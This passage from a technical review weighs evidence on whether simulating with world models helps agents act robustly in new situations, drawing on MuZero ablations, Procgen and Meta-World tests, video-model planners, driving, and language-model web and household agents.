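P(better action ranks first) = Φ( (1.0 − 0.6) / (√2 × σ) )
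```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Basis of the choice | Picks the better action | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 70% | 0.88 |
| Model with σ = 0.2 | 92% | 0.97 |
| Model with σ = 1.0 | 61% | 0.84 |

Simulation improves on the habit when σ is 0.2 and does harm when it is 1.0. The break-even point is about 0.54.

To choose between two actions, an agent only needs to rank them correctly, so errors shared by both predictions cancel. When the errors have a correlation of 0.96, even a model whose errors have a standard deviation of σ = 1.0 picks the better action 92% of the time.

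The agent could also keep its habit and depart from it only when the model predicts a large enough advantage for the other action. With σ = 1.0, the best threshold for that advantage is about 2.1, and the agent then chooses correctly 71% of the time, slightly more often than by habit alone. With σ = 0.2, the best threshold is about 0.08, and the agent is right 93% of the time. But to choose the best threshold, the agent has to know how noisy its model is. If it keeps the threshold of 0.08 in a new situation where σ has risen to 1.0, it is right only 62% of the time.

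Simulation makes an agent more robust if its habit loses more accuracy than its model in new situations. Suppose the habit is right 95% of the time in familiar situations and 70% in new ones, and the agent always follows the model when it simulates. If the model's error σ is 0.2 in familiar situations, simulation lowers the success rate there by 3 percentage points. If σ stays at 0.2 in new situations, simulation raises the success rate there by 22 points, so the robustness gain is 25 points. If σ rises to 1.0, simulation lowers the success rate there by 9 points, and the robustness gain is −6 points.

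### Rules of movement and routes through a maze

A policy and a world model usually learn from the same recordings, but they can fail in different situations because they have to learn different things. In a 10-by-10 maze, the world model has to predict whether a move succeeds, which depends only on the walls around the agent's cell. Each of the four sides either has a wall or doesn't, so there are 16 possible patterns, and a few training mazes probably contain nearly all of them. The policy has to choose the best move, which depends on the whole layout, since one extra wall near the exit can turn the shortest route into a dead end. The grid has 180 places for an inner wall and therefore 2¹⁸⁰ possible layouts.

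A model that has learned how walls block movement can predict the result of each move in new maze layouts, whereas a policy would have to learn something close to a general procedure for finding routes. Looking ahead helps most in situations like this, which fits the results of Sobal and colleagues, whose planner found its way through new mazes after training in as few as five.

With other kinds of novelty, the policy may generalise further than the model. Suppose the T-shaped block in Push-T is heavier than any in training. A policy that keeps pushing until the block reaches the target may still succeed, whereas a planner will predict incorrectly how far each push moves it.

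### What search contributes to MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues tested what planning contributes by training versions of MuZero that used tree search at different stages. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, control of simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. Search can improve training by giving the policy better targets to imitate, and by choosing better actions so that the agent collects more useful experience. The table shows the median score across tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

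| Use of tree search | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond one step, and only to compute training targets | 46.7 |
| Training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both uses during training | 90.3 |
| Both uses during training, and choosing actions at test time | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training. Once trained on the search results, the policy usually performed almost as well without search at test time. The simulated cheetah kept 95% of its score, and the agent for the Atari game Hero kept all of it. In those tasks, the policy rarely made mistakes that search could correct.

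Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a double pendulum, were exceptions where search at test time helped a lot. MuZero won 72% of its Go games against a strong amateur-level program with search and 40% without it. In Acrobot, its score fell by about two thirds without search. Sokoban fell in between, with 97% of puzzles solved with search and 85% without. Even in Sokoban and Go, policies that had learned from searches only two steps deep during training performed reasonably well.

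More search at test time didn't reliably help. In the seven tasks other than Go, searching with the normal number of simulations, between 10 and 50 per move, raised the score by 7.4 percentage points over not searching. But with 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal number. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that compounding errors in the model may be responsible.

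### Search with perfect predictions

To find out how much the model's errors mattered, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator. This removed errors in the predicted dynamics, but the agent still used its learned policy to guide the search and its learned value function to score the end of each rollout. The median gain over normal MuZero was only about 2 percentage points with 25, 125 or 625 simulations. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the agent scored more than twice as much as normal MuZero with 625 simulations, but there the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which a player can't see.

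A second experiment exposed a problem with the value function. MuZero's search normally favours moves to which the policy assigns high probability. The researchers replaced this with breadth-first search, which examines every move at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the true simulator supplied the predictions.

In Sokoban, an agent that used breadth-first search with a perfect simulator did much worse than the policy without search. The player has five possible actions, so five simulations were enough for the agent to try each action once. It then took the one that led to the state with the highest estimated value. Because the simulator predicted the next state perfectly, only the value estimates could be wrong. The value function had learned mostly from states that the policy visits, so its estimates for other states were probably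 less accurate, and breadth-first search made the agent compare those states too.

A new situation may cause the same problem, because it also takes the agent to states the value function hasn't learned from. Planners that score states by their distance from a goal don't need a value function, but the AnyGoal results on TwoRoom suggest that this score can be misleading too.

### New mazes for Pac-Man

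Hamrick and colleagues then tested planning in unfamiliar mazes using Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 computer-generated mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same program and on the game's standard maze, which a person had designed. The standard maze differs from the generated ones in the number of ghosts as well as the layout.

With the learned model, reward rose very slightly up to 125 simulations on both types of maze, then dropped sharply. Across all search budgets, the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the reward was −0.54 for both types. With the true simulator, the correlation was +0.25 for generated mazes and +0.33 for the standard one, and reward didn't start to fall until 3,125 simulations.

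The simulator helped most when the agent had trained on few mazes, as we would expect if search with accurate predictions corrects a weak policy. Even then, performance levelled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the test mazes. The researchers plotted the scores but didn't tabulate them, so we can't calculate the exact gain in robustness. The identical correlations suggest that search with the learned model was no more useful in the standard maze than in generated ones.

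Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning can make up for small changes if the model is good enough, but that planning isn't enough on its own for strong performance in new situations. They also point out that search works badly, even with a perfect model, if the policy and value function don't generalise, but that the agent may not need a model at all if they do.

The agents trained on few mazes fell between the two cases. Their policies were too weak to do well alone but good enough for a search with accurate predictions to improve on them. The dilemma is also weaker when a rollout is long enough to reach the reward, because the agent then needs no value estimate. The tests covered single tasks that were mostly deterministic and fully observable, and the researchers suspect that many of the tasks don't require much reasoning.

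### Better models and more varied training

MuZero's model may have been too poor for a fair test of planning. It learns only to predict rewards, values and actions, so it may ignore parts of the environment that become important in a new level. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether self-supervision helps, which means training the model to predict something about the observations as well as the reward. One version reconstructs images. A contrastive version learns to recognise which future observation belongs with the current one, and a self-predictive version predicts its own future latent states.

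The researchers used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels per game and then played new ones. For a comparison without planning, the researchers built a Q-learning agent, which learns the value of each action directly, with the same code and network design as MuZero. They also gave this agent a learned model that shaped its internal representation but wasn't used to choose actions. The scores below are averages over the games, on a scale where 0 and 100 are each game's reference minimum and maximum.

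| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 51 | 36 | 15 |
| Q-learning with a model | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Q-learning with a model and image reconstruction | 66 | 54 | 12 |
| MuZero | 72 | 50 | 22 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 75 | 57 | 18 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 78 | 63 | 15 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 79 | 64 | 15 |

Planning made the agent better on new levels but not more robust. MuZero beat Q-learning by 21 points on training levels and by 14 on new levels, so its robustness gain, the change in its lead, was −7 points. The gain was also −7 against the Q-learning agent that had a model, and −6 when both agents reconstructed images.

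These figures compare agents that trained separately, so they include planning's effects on both learning and the final choice of action. Each score is the median of only three to five training runs, but the difference has the same sign in all three comparisons.

Self-supervision did reduce the drop. Adding self-prediction to MuZero raised its score by 7 points on training levels and 14 on new ones, narrowing the gap by 7 points. Anand and colleagues also found that when agents had equal training scores, those with self-supervision generally did better on new levels. Self-supervision may have helped by making the model more accurate. In the game Chaser, for example, ordinary MuZero's latent states lost the character's position within five predicted steps, while the version with image reconstruction kept it. But reconstruction left the score on new Chaser levels at 24, while contrastive learning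 raised it to 89, so preserving what a person can see in the image doesn't always improve planning.

More varied training had a larger effect than planning or self-supervision. Ordinary MuZero scored between 71 and 73 on its training levels, no matter how many there were. On new levels, it scored 7 after training on 10 levels, 29 after 100, 50 after 500 and 68 with an unlimited number. Self-supervision added little with 10 training levels and much more with 100 or 500. But the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so these results concern new levels of a familiar kind.

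One of the 16 games involves finding a way through mazes, which should be the best case for planning. MuZero scored 58 on training mazes and −25 on new ones, while Q-learning scored 26 and −41. MuZero's score therefore fell by 83 points and Q-learning's by 67, a robustness gain of −16. The best of the three versions with self-supervision still scored −19 on new mazes. Planning can evidently fail in new mazes even when the rules of movement stay the same, if the model hasn't learned those rules in a reusable form or if the policy and value function guide the search badly.

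### New tasks for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues also tested the agents on Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The test tasks have similar objects and physics to the training tasks but reward different behaviour, such as pushing an object instead of picking it up. The table gives success rates in per cent, before any training on the test tasks.

| Training set | Familiar tasks, Q-learning → MuZero | New tasks, Q-learning → MuZero | Robustness gain |
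|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 85.2 → 97.6 | 6.8 → 26.5 | +7.3 points |
| 45 tasks | 55.9 → 77.2 | 10.8 → 17.7 | −14.4 points |

The positive result with ten training tasks may be partly a ceiling effect, because MuZero had almost no room to improve on familiar tasks. With 45 training tasks, there was no such ceiling, and the gain was clearly negative. MuZero failed at most of the new tasks in both cases.

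Self-supervision didn't help MuZero on new tasks. Adding image reconstruction changed its success rate from 26.5% to 25.0% after training on ten tasks, and from 17.7% to 18.5% after training on 45. The contrastive and self-predictive versions did worse than ordinary MuZero in both settings.

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons. The training data may be too concentrated on the training tasks to teach a globally accurate model. Since MuZero also learns from task rewards, its model may be biased towards features that matter only for those tasks. An agent facing a new task must also discover what earns a reward, which it can't learn from accurate knowledge of the physics. In terms of the five conditions, the agent may predict the arm's movement correctly but still rank actions by the wrong goal. After further training on the new tasks, MuZero's success rate rose to 94.1% in the ten-task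 experiment, compared with 80.1% for Q-learning. In the 45-task experiment, MuZero reached 76.7% and Q-learning 78.1%, so planning had no final advantage there.

### Policies that consult a video model

Newer systems often pair a pretrained policy with a video generator instead of training both together. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested such pairs by how often the agent completes its task, not by how good the videos look. Their agents repeat a cycle:

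1. The policy proposes several plans.
2. Software translates each plan into the form that the video model accepts, such as a text prompt, a camera path or a list of low-level actions.
3. The video model generates what the agent would see under each plan.
4. A second component scores the generated views and selects a plan or revises it.
5. The agent acts, receives a real observation and starts again.

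The main policy was a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The table shows its results without a world model and the range of its results with different world models.

| Task | Without a world model | With a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle | 50.3% | 55.4–64.8% |
| Reaching the viewpoint shown in a photo | 35.4% | 36.1–46.5% |
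| Answering questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 45.7–48.6 |
| Handling objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 44.0–46.5% |

The navigation task in the second row is the clearest test of looking ahead. In the recognition and question-answering tasks, the agent also used generated views as evidence for its answer, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean it chose better actions. With the best of 16 world models, the agent succeeded in 67 of 144 navigation attempts, compared with 51 without a world model. Choosing the best of 16 results probably overstates the benefit somewhat, but none of the models lowered the success rate.

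The robot arm succeeded four more times in 200 attempts with the best model, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between navigation and handling objects to the difficulty of predicting contact. Contact also gave planners the most trouble in Nam and colleagues' tests with true states.

Simulation helped the weaker policy more. With a version of the video model Wan2.1, a simple rule-based policy's rate of reaching the target viewpoint rose from 2.1% to 22.9%, while the vision-language policy's rose from 35.4% to 45.1%. The rule-based policy gained about twice as many percentage points, but it still did worse than the vision-language policy did without simulation. A robot policy that started at 24.0% on the arm tasks also improved, to 44.7% with one world model and 38.0% with another. Some of that improvement may come from adding a component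 that scores plans, since the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the generated video.

Success in the recognition task rose with how closely the generated views followed the intended actions; visual quality alone wasn't enough. Further training on recorded actions and observations raised Wan2.1's navigation result from 38.2% to 45.1%. With one model, raising the average number of simulated futures per episode from 3 to 11 increased success in the recognition task from 53.4% to 61.0%. This is consistent with the finding that long searches can exploit a model's errors, because these agents compared only a few plans, all proposed by a competent policy.

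None of the scenes for recognition, navigation and question answering appeared in the further training, so these improvements occurred in new buildings. Zhang and colleagues didn't report scores for familiar buildings, so we can't compute a robustness gain.

### Finding a better action to simulate

Even a perfect model can't help if none of the candidate actions is better than the habitual one. Adding more unusual candidates makes it more likely that one of them is good, but it also increases the risk of model exploitation.

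*Back on Track* (2026) proposes a way to correct a robot's policy while it runs. The planner samples candidate actions around the one the policy would have taken, varying them in directions that occur in the recorded actions. The world model also trains on "play" data, which cover a wider range of actions than the policy's own behaviour. According to the paper, the planner then exploits the model's errors less, but still does so to some extent.

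The planner only has to return the robot to a state from which the policy can finish the task. If a gripper has drifted away from a cup, for instance, the planner moves it back to a position from which the policy can grasp the cup. This should work well when a small disturbance has pushed the robot off course. It helps less when the entire environment is unfamiliar, because there may be no familiar state nearby to return to.

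*World Action Planner* (2026) tests robots on tasks that combine familiar sub-tasks and on layouts that differ from those in the demonstrations. The policy component learned from 30 demonstrations for the combined tasks and five for the new layouts. One baseline carries out a vision-language model's proposed actions without simulating them. The full system first simulates the actions and searches for improvements, and the paper attributes its advantage over the baseline to those two steps. This is close to a test of robustness, but both versions would also need to be run on familiar tasks to show whether the advantage is larger in new situations.

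*WorldArena* (2026) tested six world models that supplied the actions themselves, controlling a simulated robot on two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. They succeeded much less often than dedicated robot policies such as π0.5. This suggests using a world model to check a good policy's proposed actions before trying to replace the policy with it.

### How far ahead to look

Simulation takes time, and a car keeps moving while its computer works. In *RISE*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a driving system that decides after each predicted step whether to predict another. It can look ahead up to four one-second steps on the driving benchmark NAVSIM, or plan directly from what the cameras show.

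A small network, the gate, makes this decision. To train it, the researchers recorded how well the system planned with every possible number of predicted steps. Let q_h be the planning score, between 0 and 1, after h steps. The gate learns to continue if some greater number of steps j satisfies

```
(q_j − q_h) − λ × (j − h) > 0
```

Here λ is the penalty for each step, normally 0.005. Suppose the score is 0.900 now and would be 0.902 after one more step and 0.920 after three. One step would add 0.002, which is less than its penalty, but three steps would add 0.020 for a total penalty of 0.015, so the gate should continue. While driving, the later scores aren't available, so the gate has to estimate the benefit.

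The table compares three ways of deciding when to stop. The driving score combines measures of safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.

| Stopping rule | Average steps | Time per decision | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.03 | 264 ms | 89.5 |
| When successive predictions become similar | 2.98 | 309 ms | 89.7 |
| Estimated benefit for planning | 2.40 | 287 ms | 90.8 |

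At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 4 metres in 287 milliseconds. Judging by the differences between the rows, each additional predicted step takes nearly 50 milliseconds. The gate's rule scored best while using fewer steps than the similarity-based rule, so the extra prediction helped in only some scenes.

Lu and colleagues also grouped scenes by the number of steps that gave each its best score. In the 1,248 scenes that did best without prediction, using four steps lowered the average score from 89.9 to 88.4. In the 2,180 scenes that did best with four steps, using four instead of none raised it from 88.5 to 91.1. The researchers infer that no fixed number of steps suits every scene. But this grouping would produce some pattern like this even if the number of steps had no effect. Scenes that happened to score well without prediction would land in the first group, and their scores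 with four steps would look worse by comparison. The comparison of stopping rules is stronger evidence because the gate sets the number of steps before the scene is scored.

RISE also chooses between trajectories without simulating the consequences of each one separately. Its world model uses the car's recent motion to predict how the scene will develop. A planner generates six possible trajectories from this forecast, and the system follows the one to which the planner assigns the highest confidence.

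The tests used standard driving benchmarks and didn't deliberately change the conditions, so they don't show whether adaptive prediction makes driving more robust. The gate, which decides whether to predict further ahead, learned from recorded traffic when doing so is useful. If an elephant is on the road, the gate may end prediction too early because the scene resembles an empty street, or it may spend time on further predictions that are wrong.

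## Whether language-model agents benefit from simulating first

A language model predicts how a text continues. If the text describes a situation and an action, a good continuation describes the result, so the model can act as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* calls this implicit world modelling and adds that training on recorded interactions can make the predictions more accurate. An agent built on a language model can simulate an action by predicting the result with that same model, using a second model trained to predict, or calling a simulator as a tool, as it would a calculator. With a tool, the agent usually has to decide when a simulation is worth running.

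### One cycle on a shopping site

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early agent that simulates web pages before clicking.

1. **Propose.** The agent lists three possible actions: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box.
2. **Simulate.** The language model GPT-4o describes the page that each action would lead to, then imagines one further step from there.
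3. **Score.** The agent rates how promising each imagined sequence is. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8.
4. **Act.** The agent clicks "Electronics" on the real site, reads the real page and starts again.

An agent could instead try all three actions on the real site, but that takes time, and it can't undo some actions, such as placing an order.

*Web Agents with World Models* (2024) gives two reasons for adding a trained world model to this cycle. Leading language models predicted the effects of web actions poorly, but they chose better actions when told the effects. *RLVR-World* (2025) used one language model to propose and score actions and a separately trained one to predict the results. Improving only the predictor's training made the agent significantly more successful. These web experiments tested foresight on ordinary tasks and did not compare familiar sites with unfamiliar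 ones.

### Nine models with a perfect simulator

An agent might fail to benefit from simulation because its simulator predicts poorly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by giving agents a copy of the real environment as their simulator. An agent could try an action in the copy, see exactly what would happen, and then decide what to do in the real environment.

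The researchers tested nine vision-language models on four interactive tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling through the ice. In Navigation, it must find its way to a target using a first-person view. PrimitiveSkill requires moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban requires pushing boxes onto marked squares. Each model worked under three conditions: it wasn't told about the simulator, it could use the simulator but didn't have to, or it was instructed to simulate before acting.

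| Model | Success, no simulator | Optional | Forced | Episodes with simulation when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | almost 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |
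| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |

In Qian and colleagues' tests, the option to simulate helped two models slightly and hurt six. Their abstract reports losses of up to 5%, but the average fell by 8 percentage points for Llama-4-Maverick and by 6 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Every model did worse when forced to simulate than it did with no simulator.

The best result for simulation came from GPT-5 on FrozenLake, where success rose from 77% to 89% with optional simulation and 91% with forced simulation. Judging from the published rates, this task had 64 episodes, and GPT-5 chose to simulate in only 13 of them. The rise to 89% is about eight more successes. Each model played each episode once, so some of that gain may be luck, but the similar result with forced simulation makes a real benefit more likely.

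The researchers also used four sets of multiple-choice questions about images, most of which require spatial reasoning. Models could ask the video generator Wan2.1 to show what a change would look like, but having this option changed no model's average accuracy by more than one point. GPT-5 never called the generator, and its scores on individual sets still changed by a point, which suggests roughly how much scores vary by chance.

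### Simulations that use up the agent's turns

The forced condition may make the models look worse at using foresight than they are. Each episode ended after 15 turns, and the published algorithm counts simulated actions as turns. An agent that simulates every move once therefore gets about seven real moves.

We can estimate how many real turns an agent took by subtracting the average number of simulations from the average episode length. GPT-4o-mini took about nine real turns per episode without a simulator and only about two when forced to simulate. GPT-5-mini dropped from about seven to between three and four. An agent can't walk far in two turns, even if it understands its simulations well. But GPT-5 lost less than one real turn on average and its success rate fell by 9 points, so the turn limit probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

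When simulation was optional, most models kept nearly as many real turns as before, so those results are better evidence about judgement than the results from forced simulation. A useful further test would limit only real actions and let agents simulate as much as they choose.

### Deciding, reading and acting

A perfect simulator guarantees accurate predictions, but accuracy is only one condition for look-ahead to help. Qian and colleagues attribute the failures to three other steps.

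How often a model simulated had little to do with whether it needed help. Llama-4-Maverick simulated in almost every episode and performed worse as a result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the weakest model when working without a simulator, rarely used one when it could. Within the GPT-4o and GPT-5 families, the larger model simulated less often than the smaller one, which the researchers interpret as the larger model's confidence in its own reasoning.

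Agents often asked the simulator to confirm one guess instead of comparing several. For example, an agent that believes turning left would bring a chair into view might ask a video generator to show the chair appearing. The generator may show it whether or not the chair is there. The researchers suggest simulating several rival guesses and keeping the one that best fits what the agent can see. Vague requests also led to ambiguous videos, which confused the agent further.

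In the interactive tasks, many agents kept replanning or repeated the same actions without making progress. Episodes with more simulations had lower success rates, but this doesn't show that the extra simulations caused the failures, because harder puzzles would lead agents to both simulate more and fail more often.

GPT-4o assigned the causes by comparing what each model did with and without the simulator. Its main label matched the researchers' label in 49 of 60 cases, so the categories are a reasonable guide, but their exact frequencies are uncertain.

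None of these tests compares familiar situations with new ones, so they measure whether agents can use foresight, not whether foresight makes them robust. They also leave out Gemini and Claude, and the newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. Simulation as a tool does seem to work in some settings. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, contrasts these findings with MCP-Cosmos, which lets agents simulate calls to software tools and reportedly made such calls more successful on more than twenty tasks.

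### When a fixed procedure runs the simulation

The agent doesn't have to make these decisions itself. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure that simulates at every step and always scores the results the same way. Their agent, a 4-billion-parameter language model, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment where a typical instruction is to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet.

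At each step, the agent proposed four actions. A world model predicted the text that would follow each one, and a critic network, trained to estimate the chance of eventual success, scored the predicted situations. The agent then took the action with the highest score.

| How the agent chose | Success |
|---|---|
| One proposed action, no comparison | 54.4% |
| Most common of four proposals | 56.9% |
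| Critic, with predictions from an untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with the true results | 70.4% |

Simulation with the trained model scored 9.5 points higher than a majority vote over the same four proposals. By contrast, even perfect simulations rarely helped in the tool-call results. The fixed procedure may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that the critic had learned from experience with these tasks, while Qian and colleagues' models had to judge the simulated results without such training.

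The researchers estimated each action's chance of success by playing on from it three times. Measured against these estimates, the critic ranked only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly, but it got 11 of 12 right when one action had always led to success and the other never had. A critic can therefore be useful despite many ranking errors if it tends to make them where the choice matters little.

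The experiment also shows that a perfect simulator can reveal information the agent has not yet observed. The trained world model predicted 99.7% of results exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when an action revealed new objects. Opening a closed drawer in a copy of the environment reveals its contents, which a learned model has no way to determine. When Gao and colleagues deleted newly revealed objects from the true results, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%. This drop probably overstates the value of seeing hidden objects in advance, because deleting a full drawer's contents makes it look empty to the critic. Qian and colleagues' simulator may also have revealed hidden information on the navigation task, where the agent saw only part of the scene.

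*Seer* (2026) divides the work similarly for agents that do online research. One component predicts what a tool call would return, and another compares the possible calls before the agent runs any of them. Several agents can use both components without being retrained.

### Checking a purchase before making it

An agent can also use simulation as a final check on an action it has already chosen. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls this verification and distinguishes it from simulating several futures to choose among them.

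*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a check in WebShop, an artificial shopping site where an episode ends as soon as the agent buys something. Before each purchase, a language model trained as a simulator predicted whether the item would meet the customer's request. If the simulator predicted failure, the agent kept shopping.

The check improved all seven agents, with limits of 2, 4, 10 or 50 checks per episode. Allowing up to two checks raised GPT-4-turbo's success from 17.7% to 33.3%, GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61.0% to 62.0%. With about 200 test tasks, a change of one or two points for a single agent could be chance, but the consistent direction suggests a small real benefit. More checks didn't reliably help. The researchers suggest that repeated checking changes the conversation the agent works from, which leads it into less familiar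 behaviour.

This experiment required little judgement from the agent, because a rule determined when to simulate and what to do with the answer. It also tested the agent on ordinary shopping requests, so it is evidence about foresight and avoiding irreversible mistakes, not about new situations.

### Better predictions don't always cause better actions

Without special training, language models were unreliable simulators in Li and colleagues' tests. In ALFWorld, GPT-5 predicted the environment's next response word for word 35% of the time, or 67% after seeing three examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 65% without examples and 77% with them. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 99.9% after training on 40,000 recorded episodes. Part of this improvement probably comes from learning the environment's phrasing, because exact matching counts a correct prediction as wrong if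 it is worded differently.

Some researchers train the agent itself to predict results, expecting this to improve its actions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether any improvement comes from learning to predict correctly. They trained copies of one language model to predict what follows an action in ALFWorld. They rewarded one copy for matching the true result, another for matching a result from a different moment, and a third at random. No copy was rewarded for completing tasks.

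| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success, list of actions given | Success, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True results | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrong results | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Training on wrong results improved agents almost as much as training on true ones when they had a list of permitted actions, and more when they didn't. Whatever the rewards were based on, the trained agents considered more alternatives, got stuck in loops less often and attempted fewer invalid actions. Training on true results still gave the highest success rate on a single attempt when the agent had a list.

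These agents didn't simulate several actions before choosing, so the experiment isn't evidence against look-ahead itself. But it means an agent may improve after world-model training for reasons unrelated to foresight. To show that foresight is responsible, researchers need a comparison like the one with wrong results, or one that changes the predictions while the agent is choosing. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) argues that world models should be trained to predict pages that help the agent tell competing actions apart, as well as look like real pages.

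### Simulating unfamiliar rooms

Li and colleagues also tested whether their text simulators work in new ALFWorld rooms. An agent completed each task entirely inside the simulator, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real environment. If the simulation included an object that wasn't in the real room or left out a locked door, the replay would probably fail. The table shows averages over seven agents using the 7-billion-parameter simulator.

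| Rooms | Agent acts in the real environment | Actions from the simulator, replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Familiar type, new layout | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| New types of room or new layouts | 56.6% | 54.6% |

The performance drop from working in the simulator stayed between 2 and 3 points, so the simulator had learned rules that apply in other rooms. However, it received a complete list of the objects in each new room, including the contents of closed cupboards, which a robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen would not have. Each room was therefore a new combination of parts that were all described in the input, one of the kinds of novelty discussed earlier.

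The test supports an earlier premise of the argument, that a world model can remain accurate in some new situations. It doesn't show that simulating first makes an agent more robust, because it doesn't compare an agent that simulates before acting with one that doesn't.

The simulators were less reliable with unfamiliar behaviour. In SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory, one simulator was trained only on GPT-4o's actions. The weaker GPT-4o-mini solved 12.6% of the tasks in the real environment, but its simulated solutions worked only 6.2% of the time. Training the simulator on the same amount of data from four different agents raised that rate to 10.3%, even though GPT-4o-mini wasn't one of the four. The problem resembles the one with expert recordings on Push-T.

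Shopping sites posed a different problem, because a simulator can't predict which products a search will return. GPT-4o's simulated purchases succeeded 56% as often as its real ones. Starting the simulation from real search results raised that ratio to nearly 100%.

### Agents trained to imagine

Training might help if agents use simulation badly because they have never learned how. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a single model that proposes an action, draws an image of the expected result, and continues planning from that image. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) points out that a separate simulator requires extra computation and may be mismatched with the agent. Using one model for both jobs also avoids these problems.

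The researchers trained Agima on easy versions of four games and tested it on harder ones. In Sokoban, for example, it trained with two boxes and was tested with four. For comparison, they trained the same base model on the same tasks without imagined images. The table shows success when the agent saw the real game only once every five actions.

| Game | Without imagining | Own imagined images | True images supplied | GPT-5.6 Sol |
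|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 2% | 40% | 43% | 20% |
| Pac-Man | 1% | 37% | 81% | 1% |
| Maze | 23% | 40% | 69% | 34% |
| Push-T | 1% | 18% | 47% | 1% |

Imagining helped in every game, and replacing the imagined images with true ones helped further. The second comparison changes only the predictions, not the trained model, so it shows that Agima uses what the images contain. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, had no training on these games, so its lower scores don't show whether such models would benefit from simulation.

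A second experiment comes closer to measuring robustness. It used two sets of Sokoban puzzles in which a tempting push can make the puzzle unsolvable, with two-box and four-box versions. The agents had to plan the whole solution without seeing the real board again. The two-box versions are familiar only in their number of boxes, because the researchers selected these puzzles for their traps.

| Agent | Deadlock puzzles, 2 → 4 boxes | Fork puzzles, 2 → 4 boxes |
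|---|---|---|
| Without imagining | 12% → 1% | 15% → 1% |
| Imagines one plan | 22% → 27% | 87% → 22% |
| Also checks alternatives to single moves | 30% → 32% | 84% → 32% |
| Compares whole plans | 60% → 24% | 93% → 22% |

All three forms of imagination helped on puzzles with four boxes. But the robustness gain from imagining one plan is +16 points on the deadlock puzzles and −51 on the fork puzzles. The agent without imagination solved so few puzzles to begin with that its score could hardly fall, which lowers the gain. The results therefore show that imagination lets agents solve harder puzzles, but not whether it reduces the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar ones.

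Comparing whole plans is closest to what people usually mean by simulating alternatives. On deadlock puzzles with two boxes, comparing plans raised success by 38 points over imagining a single plan, but with four boxes it lowered success by 3 points. The benefit may have disappeared because errors compounded in the longer puzzles.

The researchers then trained the agents further on three-box puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for solving the puzzle. This training changed when the agents simulated. Before it, an agent that imagined a second plan had seen its first one fail only 32% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 100%, so the agent no longer imagined alternatives to a plan that already worked. Agents that checked single moves also did so more often at points where a wrong push would ruin the puzzle. Success improved on four-box puzzles too, while the agent without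 imagination stayed near zero on both trap sets. Agents therefore seem able to learn when to simulate, which Qian and colleagues' models judged badly, at least within one kind of puzzle.

### World models written as code

An agent can also write its world model as a computer program while it plays. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), agents did this in 22 of 25 games. In six games, they extended the program as new levels introduced hazards, doors or pressure plates. An agent can deal with changed rules this way by adding each new rule once it has worked it out, without retraining a network on thousands of examples. It can also test the program against past events. In one game, an agent planned 42 actions, carried out some of them, and confirmed that its program reproduced twenty real frames before continuing.

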